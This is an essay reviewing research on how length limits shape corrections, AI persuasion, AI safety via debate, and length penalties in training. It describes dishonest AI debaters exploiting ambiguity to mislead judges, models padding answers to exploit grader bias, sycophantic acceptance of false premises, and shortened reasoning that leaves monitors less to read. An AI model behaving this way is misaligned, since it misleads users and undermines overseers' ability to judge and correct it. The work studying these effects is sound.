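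A correction can be much shorter when it is written for one person. If someone doubts the moon landings because the flag seemed to wave, one sentence can explain that a horizontal rod held it out. An article for everyone also has to explain the shadows and the missing stars. Suppose people who think the landings were faked have twenty reasons among them, each person holds three, and each reason takes fifty words to answer. The article needs 1,000 words, and each of these readers has to get through seventeen answers to reasons they don't hold. A reply to one of them needs only 150 words.

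*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) compared a conversation with a language model to a fixed list of facts. Its two experiments, with 472 and 1,042 participants, took place within days of the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk, an American political activist, respectively. The conversations reduced belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list did, and by 7.0 and 7.5 points more than an irrelevant conversation did, so the list reduced belief by only about one point. But a conversation differs from a list in more than length, and few facts were available to list. After the attempt on Trump, the model often argued that people should withhold judgement while so little was known, which a refuter can say briefly without having found any flaw in the claim.

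### Persuasion by volume

In other settings, more material does persuade people more. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models argued with 76,977 British adults about political issues. On average, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 percentage points of persuasion. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could.

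One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when instructed to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues identified as the most persuasive, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. That leaves six or seven inaccurate claims to correct, compared with about one in an average conversation.

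The falsehoods do not seem to explain why people were persuaded. When the researchers told a model to make information up, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use real information. A model that has to produce claims quickly may run out of good ones.

Longer exchanges may not favour the truth. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and that participants hardly noticed the difference. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up. Participants may have taken the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, much as judges with verbosity bias favour longer answers. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that models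 can use the same kind of conversation to make uncertain people believe a conspiracy theory.

The 2026 study also tested a tight limit on length. Unrestricted models wrote 294 words per message, while elite human debaters wrote 54. The researchers limited the models to about 55 words per message, roughly a fifth of their usual length, and made them wait as long as a human would take to type. The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The models' persuasive effect fell by 4.2 percentage points from about 14, so they kept roughly 70% of it, though some of the loss may have come from the waiting.

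These results are compatible with those from the brief conversations about conspiracies, where the model still wrote almost 200 words per message. Most of the persuasive effect may come from the first few hundred words. A limit of 55 words is low enough to reduce persuasion, whether the persuader is arguing for a true claim or a false one.

### When long corrections are cheap

One reply to the complaint is that AI has made long corrections nearly effortless to produce. A model can answer a conspiracy theory in seconds, with evidence that a human expert might need days to collect, and competitions like CheckThat! aim to automate the writing of entire articles. For well-documented falsehoods, this removes much of the effort that Brandolini had in mind. It helps less with new events, when the evidence does not exist yet, and it also makes false claims easier to produce.

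Corrections still take the reader's time. Someone who met ten false claims a day and spent 8.4 minutes on each, as in the conspiracy experiments, would need 84 minutes a day. The participants were paid volunteers. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would keep up such demanding conversations without a survey to complete, and think this may be the main limit on AI persuasion in practice.

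The effect may also need renewing. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in their 2026 study after five to ten months and found that the models' effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the conspiracy conversations persisted far better over two months. Part of the difference may be that those conversations addressed a specific factual belief, while people constantly hear new arguments about policy.

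### Corrections that fit in a post

Social media platforms offer much less room for corrections. On X, formerly Twitter, users can write Community Notes, short corrections that appear under a misleading post once raters who usually disagree with each other find them helpful. The claim that Einstein failed mathematics and the refutation from his school marks together take about 220 characters, which is within the 280-character limit for a standard post. The full correction takes about 440 characters and would exceed that limit.

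Short corrections from ordinary users have had little effect in experiments. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* tested them on 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. In Brazil and India they slightly reduced belief in the misinformation and willingness to share it, often by too little to be statistically significant. In the United Kingdom the effects were even smaller. Adding a link to a much longer fact-check made little difference.

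Length alone cannot explain these results, since a four-word denial was enough for the myths about the brain. The obvious difference is the source, because readers have little reason to believe a stranger who says that a post is false, and the stranger has no room to give them a reason. The rating system behind Community Notes gives them one without taking up space in the note, since a note is more trustworthy when people who usually disagree with each other approve it. The experiment on user corrections did not test such approval, so Community Notes may do better than those corrections did.

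Some readers will ask for more than a short correction, no matter who issues it. One participant in *Just the Facts* who had not changed their mind complained, "I wanted their sources." A short correction can link to its sources, but that only helps people who follow the link.

Half-truths are the hardest claims to correct briefly. In the pooled results from *Just the Facts*, belief fell by about 21 points among people who thought the moon landings were fake, but did not fall among the seventeen who believed that MKUltra continues in some form. Seventeen people are too few to prove much. MKUltra was a real CIA programme of experiments on mind control, and a correction has to concede that before it can dispute the claim that the programme continues. A reader who sees only the word "false" may conclude that it never existed.

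## AI debates with word limits

Organisers of debates between AI systems can limit how much each side says. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried very tight limits, with people playing the AI debaters. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about physics questions before a judge who did not know the subject. One debater argued honestly for the right answer and the other argued for a worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

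The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little calculation but a good grasp of concepts. One is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water and melts into that same amount of water.

In the first debates, the debaters took turns writing free-form statements of up to 350 characters. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or reply with a different one. When an honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice were denser in some places than others, the opponent asked what that meant and then changed the subject. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. The debates remained unreliable even when clever, motivated judges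 could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each one.

### Physics in 250 characters

The team then wrote stricter rules:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. It consists of a main claim and two to four supporting claims, with at most 250 characters in total.
2. Each debater may object to any part of the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges each objection.
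4. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which one.
5. When no objection remains in dispute, or the debaters reach the maximum number of rounds, the judge decides who won the last round. That debater wins the whole debate.

A 250-character limit allows about forty words, just enough to state and refute the claim that Einstein failed mathematics. The cap on supporting claims rules out a Gish gallop, and each new round gives both sides another 250 characters to argue a narrower question.

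However, the debaters found it very hard to refer precisely to an unfamiliar concept in so few words. In a debate about an iceberg containing a large air bubble, they needed to discuss "the displacement due to the iceberg". "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air bubble. "Displacement" could mean the volume of ice below the waterline, or the larger volume of water that the weight of the ice pushes aside.

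One debater exploited this asymmetry by arguing in two steps that the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, and that water therefore spills over the edge of the tub.

| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | If so, would the water spill over? |
|---|---|---|
| The ice that remains | Yes | Not necessarily |
| The ice and the air together | No | Yes |

Neither meaning of "the iceberg" makes both steps true. But the opponent could say the phrase meant the remaining ice if the honest debater attacked the first step, and switch to the other meaning if the honest debater attacked the second.

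Barnes and colleagues suggest a sentence that the honest debater could use to point out the switch. It takes up 222 of the 250 characters allowed, and they found that replies of this kind did not work reliably. The judge also can't simply reject ambiguous arguments, because an honest debater with so little space will write ambiguous ones too.

### Asking a copy of the opponent

The team's main remedy was an early version of cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent as it was when it wrote the statement being challenged. The question and the answer are each limited to 200 characters.

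In the iceberg debate, the honest debater can ask a copy of its opponent whether the displacement includes the air's displacement. It then attacks the second step if the copy says no, or the first step if the copy says yes. If copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge spends no time on it unless a debater presents an answer as evidence.

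In theory, cross-examination lets a short debate settle questions about things too large to describe in it. When debaters halve a long calculation to find a mistake, for example, the claimant has to describe its state at the midpoint. If the full description would be longer than the debate, the claimant can only summarise it, and a huge number of states may fit the summary, so the challenger cannot tell which half contains the mistake. With cross-examination, the challenger can ask copies of the claimant about one detail of the state at a time. This extends the questions that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose answers may need exponentially long proofs.

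Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team used substitutes. In one version, each debater had a partner who left the room. If a debater suspected that the opponent had adapted an answer to what came later in the debate, the opponent's partner could come back, read only the earlier part, and answer the same question.

Two other changes helped to save space or make better use of it. Debaters could number a piece of earlier text and refer to it as "(3)", which the judge could trust to mean exactly those words. Both debaters got an equal chance to build a case and to attack the other's. In earlier debates, the dishonest side had often divided the problem up in a misleading way and then made claims that were individually true. An honest debater who could only attack that case seemed to do worse than one who could also present a better way of looking at the problem. So even when each refutation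 is short, it may help to have room for a correction as well.

Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination helped in practice, but they based this on a few examples rather than on judges' success rates with and without it. Cross-examination also does nothing about obfuscated arguments, the problem the team turned to next, because a debater has to know roughly where a flaw is to ask about it.

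### Longer speeches and checked quotations

Later researchers used language models as debaters and allowed them more words. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran debates about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Each of the two debaters could write up to 150 words in each of three rounds. In consultancy, the comparison format, a single adviser could write up to 300 words per round, so judges saw at most 900 words in both formats. The models often missed a target length, so the researchers asked debaters for 100 words and rejected arguments shorter than 70 or longer than 150.

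| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A program checked whether each quotation matched the story exactly and marked it as verified or unverified. This made some refutations very short, since a single line from a story can disprove a claim about it. Model judges did worse when debaters could not quote the story. They did better when debaters could only quote, because arguments gave the dishonest debater a way to mislead them.

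Human judges still chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates. Khan and colleagues read all of these and found that the honest debater chose quotations badly in 67% of them, often overlooking a line that would have settled the matter. In these cases, a refutation would have fitted within the limit. In 26% of the mistaken debates, the true answer was hard to show with quotations, and in 14% it required inferences beyond what the story said. Some debates had more than one problem. A larger allowance might have helped in these last two groups, but the researchers did not test this.

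*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) kept the limit of 150 words per turn and used nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science, with language models as the judges. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters could quote a text the judge couldn't see, but gave little or no benefit on other questions.

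More recently, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gave each debater three turns of 100 words, to keep human judges' attention. The debates were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and had no hidden text to quote. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Results varied among model judges, with GPT-5.2 improving from about 85% to 90% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%.

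A judge guessing between two answers would be right half the time, so 57.6% is a much weaker result than the 88% for debates about stories. The difference between 100 and 150 words per turn probably explains little of this gap. The researchers had trained and selected the judges of the story debates, who also had verified quotations to rely on.

### Judges who prefer longer arguments

Both 2024 studies limited speeches partly because of verbosity bias, a judge's tendency to prefer the longer text when it is no better. Khan and colleagues tested for it by asking debaters for 100, 200 or 300 words and having them compete on 291 questions. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, debaters with more words won more often. Longer arguments can also contain better evidence, and the tournament could not fully separate that effect from verbosity bias.

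*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates the effect of length from that of added information, though only for single answers, not debates. It used 50 pairs, each containing an answer and a longer version that elaborated on it without adding facts. Three of the model judges preferred the longer versions, scoring between +0.24 and +0.44, where zero means no preference for either length. A Claude model slightly preferred the shorter ones, at −0.12. When the longer answer was more complete, these four judges correctly identified it as such 88% to 100% of the time. Verbosity bias therefore depends on the judge, and even a biased judge may detect when the extra words are useful.

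*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In each debate, one copy of a model defended the true answer to a question, such as whether sharks can get cancer (they can), another copy defended a common false answer, and a third judged them. Each side wrote one speech, with no rebuttals. Both sides had the same word limit, which the researchers varied from 30 to 300 words in steps of 30.

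The main measure gives more weight to mistakes the judge was confident about:

*confident error rate = total confidence in wrong choices ÷ total confidence in all choices*

Suppose a judge decides four questions with confidence 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, which add up to 3. If the judge gets only one wrong, the rate is 30% (0.9/3) when that decision had confidence 0.9, and 20% (0.6/3) when it had confidence 0.6. The rate can therefore fall even if the number of mistakes stays the same.

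For most of the models, the rate was lowest at limits of 90 to 120 words. At higher limits, it rose again for Mistral 7B and two other models but stayed fairly low for Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that answers of 30 to 60 words lack the detail needed to tell truth from confident falsehood, while those above 200 words may overwhelm the judge with rhetoric.

This would mean that both very tight and very loose limits favour falsehood. But the researchers told the truthful side to explain its answer neutrally and concisely, and the false side to be forceful and emotional. With 300 words available, the truthful side may have stopped early while its opponent went on persuading. An honest debater who was trying to win might have used the extra room well. The best length may also differ for larger models, or for debaters who can reply to each other.

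Long debates may be harder to judge even when neither side has an advantage in length. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rank the arguments in debates by strength, and compared the results with a ranking calculated from which arguments supported or attacked which others. In debates based on the play *Twelve Angry Men*, the average correlation was 0.25 for an act with 11 arguments, but 0.10 and −0.02 for acts with 39 and 33. Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning raised these to 0.43, 0.33 and 0.28, and reduced the models' biases about the length and position of arguments. The acts also differ in content, and all four models date from 2024, so current models may perform better.

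### Adding one more reason

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people are also vulnerable. The 369 participants each read one of 68 debates written by language models, in which one side accused the real culprit in a detective story and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each side introduced the case, made its argument and then gave a rebuttal.

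In 64 of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit a weakness in human judgement, and left the other side's text unchanged. The four techniques they used were greater length, jargon, logical fallacies, and emphasis on whatever the reader saw first. Across all four, judgements shifted towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would otherwise have won half its debates would therefore win about 59%.

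The estimated shift for added length alone was 11.1 points, the largest of the four, but it was not statistically significant by itself (confidence interval −0.8 to 22.3). The longer versions also included another supporting reason, which a sensible judge might find relevant, so the experiment tests the effect of giving one side room for another reason more than the effect of padding.

Liu and colleagues also selected the debates for their effect. They tried each rewritten version on six language models and kept it only if at least one changed its verdict in favour of the rewritten side and none changed in the opposite direction. An ordinary debater who wrote a little more might therefore gain less than these estimates. But reinforcement learning would select a debater's arguments in a similar way, because it rewards whatever changes verdicts.

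People who noticed the manipulation seemed to resist it. The 88 participants who correctly identified which side was biased chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive. This is consistent with the benefit of verified quotations in the debates about stories, though it doesn't prove that focusing on physical evidence made participants more accurate.

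### Who speaks last

In Kovařík and Carey's model, speaking last could decide the debate. The experiments do not show a consistent advantage.

In the detective debates, the first speaker did better. Judges identified the culprit 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, there were only four stories, and the honest side spoke first in every debate about two of them and second in every debate about the other two, so the difference may come from the stories themselves. The innocent suspects were the ones whom readers of the original stories had suspected most, so a few particularly misleading stories could skew the results. Running every story in both orders would have separated the effect of speaking order from the effect of the stories.

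Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in the accuracy of model judges between debates in which one side always replied second and debates in which both sides wrote at the same time. Yet *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* had both sides write simultaneously because earlier work had found that judges could favour the second speaker.

Simultaneous speeches remove the advantage of replying last, but neither side can answer claims first made in the final round. A dishonest debater can save a misleading claim for that round, knowing that the judge will never see a reply. The 2019 rules partly avoid this problem by letting each side object after seeing the other's argument.

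### One critique may be enough

If refutations are short, a single reply might provide most of the benefit of a full debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) by varying the number of speeches. One model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a logic puzzle. A second model, the critic, accepted or rejected the answer and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the full version, both debaters also wrote rebuttals.

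The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising incorrect ones. Debate raised this score, compared with consultancy, in three of the five combinations of models tested. The gains were about 14 points for Gemini models and 16 for Claude models on the logic puzzles, and 7 to 14 points for Qwen models on programming, depending on the instructions to the judge. The other two combinations showed no benefit.

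In the three successful cases, the first critique produced nearly all the gain. Judges who saw only the proposed answer and that critique gave the same verdict as those who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. On programming problems, judges given a second adviser but no critic still did worse than judges who saw a debate, so the benefit did not come only from having more text to read.

A critique helped only if the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked what the critic said. For one of the unsuccessful combinations of critic and judge, the researchers reviewed correct verdicts that the judge had reached with and without a critic. The judge had worked through the problem in 67% to 82% of these verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It had started summarising the critic's opinion instead of testing it, and more rebuttals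 would not have fixed that.

Wrong answers to programming problems and logic puzzles are also unusually easy to refute in a few words. A program is correct only if it works for every permitted input, so one counterexample proves it wrong. If a program should find the largest number in a list but starts by assuming that the largest is 0, the critic can write "Try −3, −5." The judge can work out in a few steps that the program returns 0 instead of −3. In the logic puzzles, the solver has to infer a rule from example grids of coloured squares and apply it to a new grid. The critic can point to a square in an example that the proposed rule gets wrong.

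Both tasks are thus like checking the claim that all twenty parts of a machine passed inspection. One failed part refutes it, but there is no equally short proof that a program always works. Consistent with this, debate in the successful combinations reduced the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct answers they rejected stayed roughly the same.

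In the iceberg debate, by contrast, a single critique would probably not have been enough. The honest debater could have objected that the displacement did not increase, and the opponent could have replied that "the iceberg" meant only the ice. The judge would have needed at least one more exchange to see the contradiction. Elasky and colleagues hope that critiques can also help with tasks such as designing experiments, but did not test this.

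The critics in the experiment were also fairly honest. They could agree with the proposer, and when they erred, they mostly accepted wrong answers rather than inventing flaws, so the proposer had few false objections to rebut. A critic trained to win debates might invent plausible flaws in correct answers, which would make rebuttals more useful. The experiment measured only how well judges assessed answers and did not train any debaters.

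### Choosing the limits

Researchers have tested some of the main choices about length, mostly with model judges:

| Choice | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same limit for both sides, shorter or longer | Agarwal and Khanna, with model judges | Fewest confident errors at 90 to 120 words for most models |
| More words for one side | Khan and colleagues, with a model judge; Liu and colleagues, with people | The longer side won more often with the model judge; the effect on people was uncertain |
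| More rounds or rebuttals | Khan and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues, with model judges | Little or no improvement |
| Speaking order | Kenton and colleagues, with model judges; Liu and colleagues, with people | No significant effect with models; unclear with people |
| A limit on each claim instead of each speech | No direct comparison in these experiments | Unknown |
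| A long text from the claimant, of which the judge reads only the disputed part | Not tested in these experiments | Unknown |

The finding about rounds covers several kinds of task, from stories to programming, although two of the three studies used some of the same questions. Kenton and colleagues cut debates from three turns to one, which removed two thirds of the words and every chance to reply, and accuracy did not fall significantly. Khan and colleagues tried up to six rounds and got the best results from model judges after only one or two. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, became markedly less accurate after the second round. But extra length cannot help debaters who don't use their later speeches well. Models trained to debate might learn to expose inconsistencies that the untrained models in these studies missed.

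Organisers can't give the honest side extra words to compensate for longer corrections, because nobody knows in advance which side is honest. They can only set different limits for different roles, such as proposer and critic. A long limit for the proposer and a short one for the critic would suit programming problems, in which a long program may have a short counterexample, but would suit a half-truth poorly if it takes a sentence to state and a page to correct.

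Unequal limits are riskier when the judge reads everything, since the debater who writes more may win for the wrong reasons. In the theoretical methods that require a claimant to write out every step, the judge checks only the step the challenger names. An experiment could test this approach by giving the claimant several thousand words, letting the challenger mark one sentence, and showing the judge only that sentence and the lines it depends on.

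A limit per speech lets the debater decide how many claims to make. A debater with 150 words can make fifteen claims of ten words each, which leaves an opponent with the same limit ten words to answer each one. A limit of ten words per claim would not prevent this, and would make every claim more ambiguous. The 2019 rules instead limit the number of claims and give the disputed one its own round. In a round with four supporting claims, each gets fewer than 63 characters, but whichever objection the debaters pursue then gets up to 250 characters of argument from each side. Corrections get more room only where the two sides disagree, and the honest debater still has to explain the disputed point within 250 characters.

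## Length penalties in training

A length penalty in training slightly lowers a model's score for every extra word, and the model learns what to leave out. Developers have good reasons to want shorter outputs, but a model can also shorten its outputs by not correcting a user who is wrong.

### The case for short answers

Developers penalise length partly because many graders overrate long answers. Among the judges in *Judging the Judges*, Llama 3.3 most strongly favoured longer answers that added no facts, scoring +0.44, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04. A judge that scored +0.44 and never declared a tie would pick the padded answer 72% of the time.

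A model trained against such a grader can raise its score by padding its answers. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model partly on everyday requests, such as writing and conversation. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering. For these requests, the grader was a reward model, trained to predict what people prefer, which gave scores from −5 to 5. Without a length penalty, the answers grew rapidly while the reasoning stayed about the same length. With a penalty, the answers were shorter and the reasoning grew longer. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the model had been exploiting the grader's bias toward longer answers. That is plausible, but the comparison covers only length, so it does not show whether the longer answers were worse.

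Long reasoning also costs money. Zhu and Li (2025), in their survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, say that models reason at needless length even on trivial questions, which wastes computing power and slows replies. They add that very long reasoning does not consistently improve accuracy. Developers measure the length of reasoning in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three quarters of an English word. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, give the example of two friends who want to raise $200 and have earned $83 and $91. A model used 265 tokens to work out how much they still needed. After training that rewarded brevity, it used 54.

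Length can mislead people as well as model judges. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. A short answer at least gives the reader fewer claims to check.

### When accepting a false premise is shorter

A length penalty can teach a model to accept the false premise of a question such as "Why did Einstein fail mathematics?" The model can make up a reason in one sentence, but to correct the premise it has to say that he didn't fail and give some evidence. Training will favour the made-up reason unless the grader scores the correction high enough to offset the penalty for its extra length.

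Some evidence suggests that models use fewer words when they go along with people. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,375 responses by eight models to Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly. Other users had judged all of these posters to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were on average 124.5 characters (about twenty words) shorter, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. However, yes-or-no verdicts that the researchers elicited separately had no reliable link to length. The posts also asked for moral judgements, and the gap may differ for questions of fact.

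Sometimes the false answer is the longer one. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a set of safety tests for language models, includes a question about which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National wins the elections. Its example of a bad answer names Italy and invents a confidential agreement, with a code name, between the French and Italian leaders. "None, as far as I know" would have been much shorter. A length penalty should do less harm when a question asks for details that don't exist than when it asks for a simple yes, because inventing the details makes the false answer longer.

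The effect also depends on which text the penalty covers. A penalty on the visible answer can teach a model that has noticed a false premise not to mention it. A penalty on the reasoning may stop the model from checking the premise at all, and it leaves less text for anyone monitoring the model. In most research on length penalties for mathematics, the penalty counts the whole output, and the reasoning is usually far longer than the answer.

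### Rewarding only correct answers

For questions with a known answer, a common reward, which Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Think Dense, Not Long*, is

*reward = 1 − γL if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise*

where *L* is the length in tokens and γ is the penalty per token. A wrong answer earns nothing, however short it is.

In an invented example, a user asks a question with a false premise. A correction takes 90 tokens, an answer that accepts the premise takes 40, and γ is 0.002. The correction earns 1 − 0.18 = 0.82 if the grader passes it. The false answer earns 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 if the grader passes it and 0 if not. If the grader always passes the correction, the false answer earns more on average only if the grader passes it more than

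*0.82 / 0.92 = 89%*

of the time. Higher penalties make the correction much more vulnerable:

| γ | Reward for the correction | Reward for the false answer, if it passes | Pass rate above which the false answer earns more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 95% |
| 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 89% |
| 0.005 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 69% |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 17% |

A grader may also reject good corrections. If it passes only 60% of them, the break-even rate at γ = 0.002 falls from 89% to 53%. A grader could easily make this mistake if it compares each answer with a key whose author believed the false premise. If it rejects every correction for that reason, training will teach the falsehood even without a length penalty.

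These rates assume that a grader sometimes catches a particular false answer and sometimes misses it. A grader that always makes the same mistake on a question is more dangerous under GRPO, a popular training method. GRPO generates a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary. It then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

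Suppose one answer in a group of eight corrects the premise and seven accept it, with the same lengths as before. If the grader doesn't distinguish the correction from the false answers and passes all eight, length is the only difference left for training to act on, so the correction gets −2.65 and each false answer gets +0.38. If the grader passes only the correction, the correction gets +2.65 and each false answer gets −0.38. A penalty ten times smaller would give the same numbers, because the division removes its size, so a developer can't make the penalty safe just by making it small.

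For models that reason at length, γ has to be much smaller, since at 0.002 any output over 500 tokens would earn less than zero. Suppose γ is 0.00005 and the model reasons for 5,000 tokens before either answer. The correction's extra 50 tokens lower its reward by only 0.0025 points, and the false answer earns more only if it passes over 99% of the time. But if the model could skip 1,000 tokens of reasoning by not checking the premise, the break-even rate would fall to 93%. For such models, checking the premise adds more to the length penalty than explaining the correction does.

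### Subtracting a penalty from a preference score

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so developers often subtract the penalty from a reward model's score. In the example with γ = 0.002, the correction is 50 tokens longer than the false answer, so it must score more than 0.10 points higher to earn a higher reward. Here a false answer still benefits from being shorter, even if the reward model detects that it is false.

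Whether 0.10 is a lot depends on the grader's scale and preferences. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse when training on human preferences makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs. They prove that with light training, agreement becomes more common if answers that agree score higher on average than answers that correct. Adding a length penalty to their condition gives

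*advantage of agreeing = score for agreeing − score for correcting + γ × extra tokens in the correction*

They also give a formula for stronger training. If all agreeing answers have the same reward, and so do all correcting ones, training multiplies the odds of agreement by *e*<sup>*β* × advantage</sup>, where *β* measures how strongly training pursues the reward. The table shows the result for a model that accepts the premise 20% of the time before training, with *β* = 10:

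| How much higher the grader scores the correction | Acceptance after training, no penalty | Acceptance after training, γ = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 1% | 3% |

With an indifferent grader, the penalty doubles the share of answers that accept the falsehood. With a grader that clearly prefers corrections, the model still improves, though slightly less than it would without the penalty. The penalty would make little difference to a model that almost never accepts false premises before training, because this kind of training can only reinforce what the model already does.

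Real graders differ widely in how easily a user can sway them. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions for which they had preferred the right answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models switched to it in 11.7% to 86.9% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. The harm from a given length penalty could therefore range from almost none to serious, depending on the grader.

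A subtracted penalty can also teach a model to give up. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a model may limit the penalty by stopping before it has solved the problem. Suppose a solution is worth 1 point, and 10,000 tokens of work give a 10% chance of finding it. With a penalty of 0.00002 points per token, the attempt loses 0.2 points for an expected gain of 0.1, so an immediate guess is better. The reward given only for correct answers avoids this problem as long as a long correct answer still gets a positive reward.

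### Asking for short answers

A developer can also ask a finished model to be brief, which is much easier to test than training. Le Jeune and colleagues at the AI testing company Giskard gave 17 models questions in English, French and Spanish, some based on reliable sources and others on satirical websites or misleading forum posts. Some instructions were neutral, and others asked for brevity, for example "Answer the question briefly." Three models judged the answers by majority vote.

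The requests for brevity significantly reduced resistance to misinformation in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20%. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that short answers leave out the nuance or justification needed to reject false content. In a separate test of whether models would refute false claims, a confident-sounding user had a similar effect, making 10 of the 17 do worse, by up to 15%.

The other six models showed no significant effect, so brevity does not always cause this problem. The experiment also does not show what training with a length penalty would do. A model told to answer briefly may infer that the user doesn't want the question discussed, whereas training could in principle teach it to correct people in fewer words.

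Anthropic had trouble with a similar instruction in Claude Code, its programming assistant. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, in April 2026 the company told the model to keep text between actions to 25 words and final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail". Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. After users complained about Claude Code, the company removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April, four days after introducing it.

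Other changes to the instructions also lowered quality, and the tests covered programming, not false premises. But the case shows that a length limit can do harm even when it exempts tasks that need more words, because the model has to recognise those tasks and ordinary tests may not reveal when it fails to.

Asking a model to be brief does not reliably shorten its output. Ling and colleagues asked a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model to "output as little as possible". On problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, its average output grew from 12,816 tokens to 13,783, and its accuracy fell from 54.7% to 49.7%.

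### Accuracy under length penalties

Training with a penalty does shorten outputs, but often at some cost in accuracy. Peng and colleagues trained a small model on competition mathematics with and without the reward 1 − γL, and tested it on four sets of problems, here in order of difficulty:

| Test | Accuracy without penalty | Tokens | Accuracy with penalty | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 87.2% | 1,424 | 77.2% | 224 |
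| MATH500 | 89.5% | 2,843 | 89.1% | 2,036 |
| AMC23 | 82.3% | 4,468 | 79.4% | 3,226 |
| AIME25 | 30.8% | 7,994 | 27.5% | 6,437 |

Peng and colleagues emphasise that a length penalty can hurt performance on hard problems, which need long reasoning. But the largest loss, ten percentage points, was on the easiest test, where the model cut 84% of its tokens. A penalty can evidently remove necessary steps from easy problems too. The two versions were trained with slightly different algorithms, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

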